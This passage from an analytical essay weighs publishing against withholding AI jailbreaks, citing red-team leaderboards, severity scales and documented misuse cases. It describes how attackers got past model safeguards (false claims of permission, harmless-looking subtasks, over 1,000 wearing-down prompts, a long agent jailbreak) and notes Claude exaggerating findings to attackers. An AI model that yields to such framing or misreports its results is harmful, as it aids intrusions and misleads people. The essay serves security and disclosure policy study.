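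None of this proves that the decision was political. But if suspicion of China or hostility to Anthropic contributed to it, the case is a poor guide to how the government would respond to a similar jailbreak in another company's model.

### The repair and its cost to defenders

Anthropic considered the technique minor but still moved to block it. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this outcome a fragile truce.

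The fix was the new classifier, which has a claimed block rate of over 99% but raises more false alarms. Anthropic says that in the few cases the classifier misses, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour couldn't be fixed without weakening the model for defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she said this had happened. Organisations that can't get Mythos 5 now do some of their security work with the weaker Opus 4.8. She worried that other American developers would also tighten their safeguards too far, fearing the government would single them out next.

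She was right about the direction of the change, but nobody has published figures on how much the classifier slowed defenders down. Her most striking example, a question about bee flatulence that Fable 5 blocked, involved the biology safeguards, so it isn't evidence about the cyber classifier.

By September, Anthropic was letting users ask Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities, though still not to develop exploits. It said this was part of the reason that the model's cyber safeguards produced 60% fewer false alarms than before. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, so within three months of the suspension Anthropic was openly allowing much of the behaviour that had led to it. This fits Moussouris's view that most of the behaviour was ordinary defensive work, but the continued ban on exploit development suggests that Anthropic still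 considered the one exploit demonstration worth blocking.

### The jailbreak Pliny held back

Pliny had previously shown little interest in delaying publication. In August 2025 he posted on X that he had broken GPT-OSS, OpenAI's new open-weight models, and listed drugs, a nerve agent and malware among the results. OpenAI had just started a $500,000 challenge for people who found and reported new risks in the models. Dataconomy (2025) noted that he had published his findings instead of submitting them privately. A private report would have achieved less than usual, because OpenAI could not repair copies people had already downloaded.

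On 24 July 2026, Pliny said he had a universal jailbreak but would withhold it for a disclosure period. He doubted that publishing it would add any danger, but worried that doing so might lead to more bans on models.

By early October 2026, no developer or independent tester had publicly confirmed that this jailbreak worked, and there was no public record that he had reported it to a vendor or released it later. He may have reported it privately. A developer can fix a jailbreak without announcing it, and an NDA could prevent him from mentioning the report. But his own statement is the only evidence that the jailbreak exists, and the dispute over his June screenshots is a reason to treat that statement with some caution.

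His use of "universal" adds to the uncertainty, because jailbreakers often use the word to mean only that a jailbreak works on many models. A prompt that gets rude jokes out of ten chatbots would be universal in that sense but unlikely to lead to a ban.

How much the delay could achieve also depends on whether he told the developers. If he did, they could use the time to prepare a fix, and his conduct would be close to coordinated disclosure. If he told nobody, the delay kept the jailbreak from people who might have copied it, but it did not help fix the models, and any attacker who found the jailbreak independently could have used it throughout. His motive would still differ from a hoarder's, but the models would be no safer than if he had hoarded it.

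He may have had nobody useful to report the jailbreak to, unless it was a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave published their criticism of developers' reporting channels ten days after his announcement.

### Whether the ban changed his behaviour

Pliny's stated reason for withholding the jailbreak fits the order of events. The government had just shown that it would restrict a model over a jailbreak. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly briefing on security research and disclosure policy, described the suspension as the first government recall of a deployed frontier cyber model and a precedent that would affect people who disclose flaws. If Pliny believed, as 0DIN did, that his own June post had caused the suspension, he had a particularly strong reason to withhold the July jailbreak.

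But in late July 2026, he could have been worried about bans because of news other than the Fable 5 suspension. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's own models, and members of both parties in Congress responded within 48 hours with a bill for an AI "kill switch", according to *Policy Pulse*. The same issue, from the week of Pliny's announcement, reported that a federal judge had ordered the deletion of published research on an iPhone exploit.

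The change in his behaviour may also be smaller than it looks. SecurityWeek's account of the June claim mentions screenshots, a general description of the method and the alleged system prompt, but no working attack on Fable 5. If he didn't publish one, he was already withholding the most useful part before the government acted. A limited delay is also compatible with his demand for open data, as long as he publishes in the end.

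Withholding a jailbreak can also benefit the jailbreaker's reputation. In June, Anthropic examined Pliny's examples and disputed them one by one, which it couldn't do with a jailbreak he hadn't shown. Whether or not he was sincere about bans, and he may have been, his announcement would have brought him some attention with very little risk of contradiction.

One person's announcement can't distinguish between these explanations, or show how many others waited or whether Pliny himself posted fewer jailbreaks after June. It does show that a prominent publisher considered bans a respectable public reason to wait, which would have seemed odd two years earlier. Comparing his posts before and after 12 June would help, particularly if he became more cautious with commercial models than with open-weight ones, which a government can't easily recall. Evidence that other regular publishers started to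 delay in the same weeks would also help.

Even if the ban did change his mind, his reasoning has a gap, because keeping a jailbreak off X doesn't stop a government from acting on it. The report that led to the suspension of Fable 5 was not a public post. Reporting a jailbreak privately to Anthropic may not stop a government either. On 30 June, the company promised to notify the US government when it identified significant jailbreaks, so someone who reports one privately to avoid a ban may be telling the government indirectly.

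The government's decisions are also hard to predict from a jailbreak's severity. The Amazon technique was narrow, but it led to two models being taken offline. In July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public after Washington lifted its restrictions on access, and the UK's AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in it within hours, according to *Policy Pulse*. The model still stayed available. This makes it hard for publishers to tell which jailbreaks are safe to post.

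Such bans also deter only some people from publishing jailbreaks. The government restricted Anthropic's models and took no reported action against anyone for finding a jailbreak. The ban harmed the company and its users, so the threat of another should matter most to a publisher who wants the models to stay available, as Pliny evidently did. A fraudster with a private jailbreak will keep quiet anyway, and someone who wants to damage an AI company may now see a ban as a reason to publish.

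## How much a published jailbreak adds, by controlled tests and severity ratings

A ban or an embargo makes sense only if the jailbreak gives attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. What a post on X adds is the difference between what attackers can do the day after it and what they could have done that day without it, using search engines, other commercial models and open-weight models.

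A published jailbreak's benefit to an attacker has two parts. One is the capability gain, which is what the jailbroken model lets him do beyond his alternatives. The other is the work he saves by not having to find a jailbreak himself. If either part is close to zero, the post adds very little. A jailbreak that took a specialist a week to find hardly matters if a free model writes the same malicious code. The post also adds little if it jailbreaks the world's best hacking model but anybody can find another jailbreak in ten minutes.

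Controlled tests measure fairly well how much work a published jailbreak saves. They measure capability gain much less well, because most of them count how often a model answers a forbidden question without checking whether the answer is better than what a search engine would return.

### Two models that held and two that broke

The best public comparison of how much searching it takes to find a jailbreak is by Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reported tests of four leading models under the same conditions. The researchers broke more than 60 publicly documented techniques into building blocks and wrote software to recombine them. They ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, on requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.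 An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, so one that worked only on cyberattack requests could qualify.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
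| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The counts come from the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Its wording suggests that 385 and 231 already include the random finds, but each model's two counts add up to its published total (448 for Grok and 249 for Gemini), so the random finds are probably counted separately.

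If each attack counts at most once, 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. On Gemini, the shares were about 2% and 46%. Both sets of attacks drew on the same public techniques, so the difference came from expertise. An expert's post can therefore save a beginner many failed attempts.

A published jailbreak saves its user roughly what it would have cost to find one. Someone with FAR.AI's software could find a universal jailbreak for Grok for $58, or for $24 if he only wanted help with cyberattacks, so a free one on X would save him at most $58. A free universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would save him over $14,000. Publication therefore adds most on the best-defended models, which are also the ones that hobbyists get the most credit for breaking.

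An ordinary criminal doesn't have FAR.AI's software, and writing it would cost far more than $58. But FAR.AI says that some of the successful jailbreaks used building blocks that a person could find in public forums and code repositories with about fifteen minutes of searching. It also warns that its figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price. For the two models FAR.AI failed to jailbreak, the figure is only a lower bound, which rises with every failed attempt.

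These results complicate the arguments both for and against publication. Every weakness that FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack, and other developers already use defences against those classes. Critics can argue that years of public posting supplied the techniques for hundreds of working jailbreaks, though publishers can reply that two developers evidently learned to block those techniques. But the techniques were just as public for SpaceXAI and Google, whose models were still jailbroken, so publication alone doesn't make a developer fix its models.

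### What skilled testers found in the models that held

"Held" means only that a model withstood the attacks in this test. FAR.AI deliberately left out some of its attacks, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, as *Policy Pulse* reported.

AISI's result is compatible with FAR.AI's. FAR.AI's software recombined techniques that were already public, which a defender can prepare for. AISI's testers could presumably devise new attacks and adapt them to the model's responses. If they needed only a few hours, their time probably cost much less than $14,000, so FAR.AI's lower bound doesn't apply to specialists.

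According to the summary of Xander Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), his team at AISI eventually broke every system it tested. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Within six months, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. A model's capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), so developers can't expect safeguards to improve just because models become more capable.

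A posted jailbreak therefore saves a specialist between ten minutes and a working day. Most potential attackers are not specialists, and they might never find a jailbreak on their own.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan, a company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, on 1 December 2026. It covers newer models than FAR.AI did. Two of its benchmarks measure how often jailbreak attempts get help with chemical or biological weapons. In these tests, a single attempt succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time on chemical requests and 2.9% on biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2% (Gray Swan, 2026).

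At those rates, twenty independent attempts would succeed at least once about 25% of the time on Astra's chemical safeguards and 69% of the time on Neon's. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker can learn from a failed approach or get stuck. Still, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which is based on TechCrunch's reporting, notes that the chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

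Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people attack anonymised models for prizes. In one set of results, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, succeeded, but those who did averaged 133 successes. Some of the others may have given up after a few minutes, and the contests include prompt injection as well as jailbreaks. Even so, the results make it unlikely that everyone who wants a jailbreak can easily find one. If skill is this unevenly spread, a published jailbreak that works gives many people something they would not have found themselves.

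Gray Swan pays for its public tests and says it keeps full editorial control, but it also does private evaluations for AI laboratories, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. The partnership doesn't seem to have led to favorable results for Nvidia. In the November 2026 contest, 11.4% of attempts to break its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded, the highest rate among the 24 models. The lowest was 0.3%, for GPT-6.1 Terra.

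### When an open-weight model will do instead

Nemotron is an open-weight model, and such models are the strongest reason to think a published jailbreak may add nothing. Davies found them about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed systems. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a study for the networking company Cisco, tested eight open-weight models with automated attacks and found weaknesses in all eight. Attackers who download such a model can also retrain it to stop refusing, and no developer can monitor their requests or ban their accounts.

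Whether an open-weight model can replace a jailbroken commercial one depends on the task. It may write fraud letters as well as any other model but be much worse at finding flaws in well-tested software. A claim that open-weight models are "just as good" needs to name the task and preferably rest on a test of it. Anthropic's June comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models, for example, didn't include harder code.

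Attackers can also switch between commercial models. FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so the security of the whole system depends heavily on the weakest capable model the attacker can reach. Hundreds of jailbreaks are available for Grok 4.5, so a new one for Fable 5 matters only for tasks that Grok does noticeably worse. This argument from substitution gets weaker as safeguards improve across the industry, because attackers would have fewer alternatives and posts about strong models would become more dangerous.

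### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

A jailbreak can get a model to comply and still produce a useless answer. The long disguises and distractions that get past a model's safety training may also make the model worse at the task. Researchers have trouble measuring this directly because checking whether bomb instructions work is dangerous and usually illegal.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and then used jailbreaks to get the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost. For example, if a model normally gets 90% of the problems right but gets 72% right when jailbroken, the tax is 20%.

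"The Jailbreak Tax" tested eight jailbreaks, mainly on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and also on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tax is the share of its accuracy that a model loses when it is jailbroken. The largest was 92%, from a jailbreak that got the model to answer but made nearly all of its answers wrong. The tax varied widely, even among jailbreaks that were about equally good at overcoming refusals.

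A count of successful jailbreaks can therefore overstate how much attackers gained, especially on technical questions where one wrong step ruins the result. But all these models date from 2024, and newer ones may keep their abilities better under odd instructions. A skilled jailbreaker can also choose a technique that does little harm to the model's abilities. Readers of a post find this harder, and beginners, who most need the post, are the least able to notice the model's mistakes.

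### Anthropic's severity scale

Developers have begun to turn these considerations into scores. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four criteria:

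- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information he already has. The top score is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
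- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the recipe to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get the recipe.

Anthropic adds up the four scores to get an initial level. Its staff can raise that level, for instance if a fix is unlikely soon or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however well known it is.

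The scale also partly accounts for the jailbreak tax. Anthropic lowers the score for capability gain if a technique produces many outputs and only an expert can tell which ones work, because the attacker still needs that expertise.

Publication mainly affects a jailbreak's discoverability score. A jailbreak gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. This agrees with Albert's defence of his easy jailbreaks, since posting a trick that anybody could find in minutes wouldn't change its score. SecurityBrief UK describes a middle case, a technique that testers can find with standard effort. A technique that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores zero, and posting it raises it to the full score.

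The draft doesn't make clear how to score an easy jailbreak that its finder reports privately. It could get the full score because it might as well be public, or zero because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. The right score depends on how likely others are to rediscover the jailbreak, which the finder's discretion doesn't affect.

### One jailbreak under the Forum's framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which resembles Anthropic's draft. Kumari's *Explained* lists four components, each scored from 0 to 3: capability gain, capability scope (how broad or powerful the unlocked capability is), ease of deployment and ease of discovery. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the rating combines severity with likelihood, and capability gain sets its minimum and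 maximum.

Suppose a hobbyist called Tomas finds a jailbreak that gets a coding model to write working attacks on known flaws in online shops. Existing tools can already do some of this, so the capability gain is small. The jailbreak works on many kinds of flaw, but it takes patience because the user often has to prompt the model through several failed versions. The scores below are invented to show how the components work.

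| Component | Tomas tells only the developer | Tomas posts it on X |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 1 |
| Capability scope | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 |
| Simple sum, before the floor and ceiling | 4 | 7 |

Posting the jailbreak changes only the ease of discovery. The model writes the same attacks on the same shops however many people know the wording, so capability gain and scope stay the same. Ease of deployment doesn't change at first either, because readers still have to coax the model as Tomas did. It may change later if somebody packages the jailbreak into a ready-made service, as users did on FlowGPT in 2023. If that raised ease of deployment to 3, the sum would be 9.

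The ceiling limits how much these increases matter. Tomas's jailbreak adds little capability, so its final rating may stay well below the usual rating for a sum of 7 or 9. If the jailbreak unlocked something no other tool could do, the floor would keep its rating fairly serious even if Tomas told only the developer. This is sensible because someone else might find it.

The ceiling should also make it harder to get a developer's attention by publishing. A hobbyist can raise a trivial jailbreak's discovery score by posting it, but its small capability gain still limits its severity rating.

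### What the ratings leave out

Both scales cover only cyber misuse. Mara's fraud letters would get no rating, and neither would a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, so a hobbyist can't use either scale to judge whether such a jailbreak is too dangerous to post.

The companies whose safeguards fail helped write the scales. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on its rubric with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes the Forum as an industry-supported non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, whose model did worst in FAR.AI's tests, is not a member and so has no obvious obligation to use the ratings.

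It makes sense to include these companies, since they know the most about jailbreaks. But capability gain largely decides the rating on both scales, and it is also where a developer has the most room to play down a finding. In June, Anthropic's main defence was that Amazon's technique gave attackers almost nothing new. Under Anthropic's own draft, a finding of no capability gain would have made the technique CJS-0, whatever its scores on the other criteria. The rule against lowering a level afterwards doesn't help much if the company can give a zero at the start. Having an outside tester score the same jailbreak independently would be a better check. Amazon's part in the drafting may also help, since it is both a partner of Anthropic and the source of the disputed report.

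Version 1.0 of the Forum's rules is a draft, and anyone can still comment on it. Kumari writes that the Forum plans to test it on different jailbreaks and will take comments until 21 December 2026.

The baseline will be harder to settle than the wording, because capability gain depends on what else is available when someone measures it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a very serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to discover Log4Shell that month, and assuming no other tool could, it would have been rated serious. A jailbreak that gets a model to do the same thing today is rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

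The scorer also has to judge whether the baseline includes only ordinary tools, or also open-weight models with their refusals removed and rival models with public jailbreaks. If it includes all of them, each newly posted jailbreak lowers the measured gain of the next one, even though attackers as a whole are better off. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called its "baselining challenge" an open question and said that common practices across the industry might help resolve it.

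A moving baseline is generally a reason to wait. Once an open-weight model matches the model Tomas broke, his jailbreak adds no capability, and he can post it with little risk even if the developer never fixed it.

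## Records of misuse, and what software data add

Severity ratings estimate what an attacker could do with a jailbreak. Investigators have also documented criminals, state-backed spies and a terrorist group using jailbreaks. But no one has publicly shown that the jailbreak in any of the best-documented cases came from a post on X, Reddit or a similar site. Research on ordinary software goes further by measuring how disclosure affected the speed of repairs and the number of attacks.

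### Five tests for harm from a public post

To show that posting a jailbreak immediately caused a particular harm, an investigator would have to establish five things:

1. The attacker used a jailbreak.
2. The jailbreak came from a public post.
3. The attacker used it after the post and before the developer fixed it.
4. The attacker had no equal substitute, such as another jailbreak or an open-weight model.
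5. The harm would not otherwise have occurred.

Suppose a fraudster copies the wording that Mara posted on 1 March and sends 5,000 letters on 8 March. Developer A blocks the wording on 20 March and finds Mara's exact text in the fraudster's account history. The case passes the first three tests fairly clearly. It fails the fourth test if he could have written equally convincing letters with an open-weight model. The fifth is a matter of degree, because without any model he might still have sent 500 clumsy letters, and some of the same people would have paid him. Mara's post would then have caused only the extra losses.

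The dates matter because the usual alternative to immediate publication is coordinated disclosure, which only delays publication. If the fraudster had first used the wording in June, a 45-day embargo would already have ended, and he might have had the wording anyway.

### What attackers' own prompts show

The best evidence of how attackers jailbreak models is the prompts they typed. Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, collected prompt logs from coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini that hackers had accidentally exposed online. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), when a model refused a request, the hackers often changed its answer simply by claiming that they had permission to do the work. IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* quotes the Talos team: "We did not encounter any sophisticated encoding or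 techniques designed to trick the models".

An attacker who can get help by telling a one-sentence lie has little use for a jailbreak from X. These logs therefore support Albert's claim that attackers would manage without such jailbreaks for hacking, but not for biological weapons, where a claim of permission is much less believable and developers' safeguards are stricter. The logs also come from hackers careless enough to leave them where others could find them, and more careful hackers may use better jailbreaks.

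Two larger attacks followed a similar pattern. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. The operators pretended to work for security companies and divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, at a speed human hackers couldn't match, though Claude also exaggerated some of its findings to the operators. Anthropic did not attribute the method to a public post.

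The second attack was on the Mexican government. The Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* (2026) reports the findings of the Israeli company Gambit Security. Hackers stole 150 gigabytes of data, including 195 million identities, from nine government systems. Claude refused at first, and the hackers sent it more than 1,000 prompts to wear down its safeguards and convince it they had permission. Somebody with a reliable public jailbreak probably wouldn't have needed so many prompts, although a few of them could have been public jailbreaks that failed.

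The hackers turned to ChatGPT when they had trouble with Claude. OpenAI said its models had refused the group's other attempts to break its usage policies. Attackers evidently look for substitutes, as FAR.AI argues, but they don't always find them.

An attack on a European telecommunications company is a more likely case of an attacker using a copied jailbreak. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* that the security company Malbear Labs found the attacker's unprotected working directory, with more than 70 session transcripts. For more than two weeks, an AI agent running on DeepSeek Flash had attacked the company and 13 organisations hosted on its systems. Its operator mostly checked in with instructions as short as "Go on". The agent's jailbreak prompt was about 78,000 characters long, and Malbear found no recorded refusals.

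The operator may have written the whole prompt, but a text as long as a short book chapter could easily include borrowed passages. Malbear hasn't said where the prompt came from. It has the text and could compare it with dated public posts, and a long verbatim match would be good evidence for the second test. The fourth test would still be a problem, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and the attacker could have used a copy retrained not to refuse.

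The harm is uncertain too. The agent reported reaching millions of patient records, but Mascellino notes that Malbear didn't say in its post whether it had checked this with any victim. GTG-1002's experience with Claude is a good reason not to rely on an agent's own account of its success.

### Jailbreaks that attackers sold or taught

Other attackers, such as those in the network Microsoft calls Storm-2139, got their jailbreaks from people they dealt with directly. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes "creators" who built tools for getting past the company's safeguards, "providers" who adapted and supplied them, and users who made non-consensual sexual images, often of celebrities. Microsoft discovered the abuse in July 2024, according to teiss, and filed suit under seal that December. A court let the company seize a website the network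 relied on. The later complaint, summarised in Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, names developers in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

These are Microsoft's allegations in its own lawsuit, but they describe the supply of tools in some detail. Microsoft identifies the public material as customers' login credentials. Members of the network collected these from public sources, used them to enter paying customers' accounts, and resold access with instructions for making harmful images. Microsoft doesn't say whether the creators started from a jailbreak on a public forum. By 2024, altered open-weight image models could also make sexual images of celebrities, so the users probably had a substitute.

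Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite two other examples to show that attackers already abuse AI models. The first, about Boko Haram, comes from Antonia Juelich at Cambridge, who held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeastern Nigeria. They told her that foreign jihadists brought laptops to one faction's camps between 2023 and 2025 and taught commanders to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. Between 30 and 50 leaders and selected fighters reportedly attended one session. Both main factions set up special units to question the models, and trained users asked their outside contacts for help when a model refused. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes her study in detail.

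This is the most serious case in the public record. One man said that advice from AI had made the group's bombs more powerful, and another said it had taught them to attack with smaller units. Both spoke from memory, and Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved the group's capabilities or claim that it had enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. ADF Magazine quotes her conclusion that users had circumvented "some safeguards". Some of the information they asked for was general and may not have needed a jailbreak.

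Nobody has published where the trainers learned their methods, though they could have read public forums. DW cites research by Yuri Neves and Emily Klein, of the counter-extremism organisation Moonshot, who found supporters of extremist groups sharing prompts and links to conversations on Telegram. That makes an online source plausible, but it doesn't connect any particular post to the camps. The documented route is private teaching by people who kept helping afterwards, and an embargo on public posts would not have stopped it.

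CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* cautions that many claims in this area rest on speculation about worst cases, and predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be cumulative. Juelich's interviews address the concern about speculation fairly well, since they describe actual use. A cumulative effect, however, would make harm hard to trace even with good records, because if AI made each of fifty attacks slightly more effective, no single attack would pass the fifth test.

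The second example is harder to trace. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention "Russian cybercriminals" without naming any, and several published cases could fit:

- Trend Micro followed a Russian speaker who used Gemini to impersonate an American veteran, probably to steal cryptocurrency from followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. He got past its safeguards by claiming to be an authorised security tester, a trick he didn't need a forum to teach him.
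- Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports on a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim, who posted a tutorial on a forum in March 2026 and released a commercial hacking tool built on jailbroken Claude models in June. He was the publisher in this case, so the important question is what his readers did, and no victim has come to light.
- OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that it linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups developing malware. Getting a model to help with malware doesn't necessarily take a jailbreak, because much of the code also has innocent uses.

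The closest thing to a documented overlap between public jailbreaking and crime involves Fable 5. On 10 June 2026, the day after the model's launch, a Russian-speaking user of a dark-web forum posted what he said was a complete jailbreak file with a demonstration. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) reports that he claimed to have extracted the model's system prompt and exploited weaknesses in it. Pliny made his claim the same day, also with an alleged system prompt.

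One of them may have copied the other, or they may have worked separately, since Anthropic's system prompts are public. ZeroFox did not verify that the forum user's jailbreak worked and reported no attack that used it.

ZeroFox also saw a forum user say that Telegram channels sold cheap jailbreak prompts. In February 2026, Google described underground services that claimed to run their own models but actually relied on jailbroken commercial models and open-source tools. If criminals can buy a working jailbreak cheaply, a free one on X saves them little money. But the sellers may get some of their jailbreaks from X, in which case public posting helps keep the price down.

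### The cases against the five tests

In the table, "documented" means published evidence directly supports a link, including detailed testimony or a company's account of its own investigation. "Inferred" means the link is a reasonable conclusion from other facts, and "missing" means nobody has published evidence for it.

| Case | Jailbreak used | From a public post | After the post, before a fix | No equal substitute | Harm would not otherwise have occurred |
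|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | Documented | Missing | Missing | Missing, and doubtful | Missing |
| GTG-1002 | Documented | Missing | Missing | Missing | Inferred for the attack's speed and scale |
| Mexican government | Documented | Missing, and doubtful | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| European telecom | Documented | Missing | Missing | Missing, and doubtful | Missing |
| Boko Haram | Documented | Missing | Missing | Missing | Inferred for part of the harm |
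| Gemini fraud | Documented | Missing, and doubtful | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The two inferences in the last column concern AI's contribution to the harm. They would count against publication only if somebody filled in the second column first. The third test can't be applied without a post that can be dated.

Developers' threat reports do not fill the gap. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the main hacking cases, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and two Chinese undergraduates whose automated research found more than a dozen possible unknown software flaws in a month. CyberScoop attributes none of these cases to a public jailbreak.

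### Why missing proof is weak evidence

The table doesn't show that public jailbreaks are harmless, because investigators who write these reports rarely try to learn where a prompt came from, and the people best placed to find out have private records. Microsoft sensibly left the prompts out of its court filings so that nobody else would use them, but this means outsiders can't compare them with old Reddit posts.

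Even a complete log may not show where an attacker got a jailbreak. The text he pasted looks the same whether he copied it from Reddit, bought it on Telegram or got it from a friend who had read it on Reddit. If he changed the wording, a search for exact matches will miss it.

The published cases are also unrepresentative. Anthropic says that it chose its most notable and novel ones, which would exclude a small-time fraudster who pastes in a two-year-old prompt. Anthropic has also analysed a broader sample of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classified them with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard database of attackers' tactics and techniques. The classification shows what the account holders were trying to do, but not who taught them to get past the safeguards.

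The absence of a traced case is only weak evidence that no attacks depended on public jailbreaks. Suppose that 20 attacks in a year did, and that investigators had a 5% chance of tracing and publishing the source of the jailbreak in each one. They would trace none of the 20 about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). If no such attacks had happened, they would trace none 100% of the time. The absence of a traced case therefore favours "no attacks" over "20 attacks" by less than three to one. Both starting figures are invented, but 5% may be too high when nobody is looking for the source.

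Rare disasters are harder still to rule out. If every published jailbreak had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a disaster, there would be about a 74% chance of seeing none after 300 jailbreaks, and a 95% chance of at least one after 3,000. People who have posted jailbreaks for three years without a known disaster can fairly say that disasters aren't common. But the models they broke in 2023 could do much less damage than today's, so the early part of that record is weaker evidence about the current risk.

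The same ignorance should restrain critics of publication, because a missing link is not evidence of harm either.

### Vendors patch faster after disclosure

Researchers who study ordinary software have largely avoided the tracing problem by comparing many vulnerabilities at once. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to compare how vendors behaved before and after a flaw became public. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch about two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment.

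For example, suppose a vendor has a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw. It would patch the flaw within 45 days about 36% of the time. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 2.5%, that figure would rise to about 68%. Roughly a third of the flaws would still be open on day 45, and anyone could read about them.

The study was observational, and finders may have been quicker to publish the flaws that vendors would have fixed quickly anyway. The study accounted for some of these differences, such as severity. Vendors patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. Vendors were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed, perhaps because a respected coordinator gets more attention than a stranger does, or because CERT/CC handled the more important flaws.

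The result strongly supports Pliny's general claim that publicity makes companies act. It is less helpful for choosing between publishing immediately and publishing on day 45, because a deadline also puts pressure on a vendor.

### Attacks rise after disclosure

In *Before We Knew It*, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş (2012) measured zero-day attacks, in which attackers exploit a vulnerability before it becomes public. They searched records of files downloaded to 11 million computers around the world for malicious files that had appeared before the vulnerabilities they exploited were disclosed. They found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited in this way, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks.

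The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Afterwards, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000, depending on the vulnerability.

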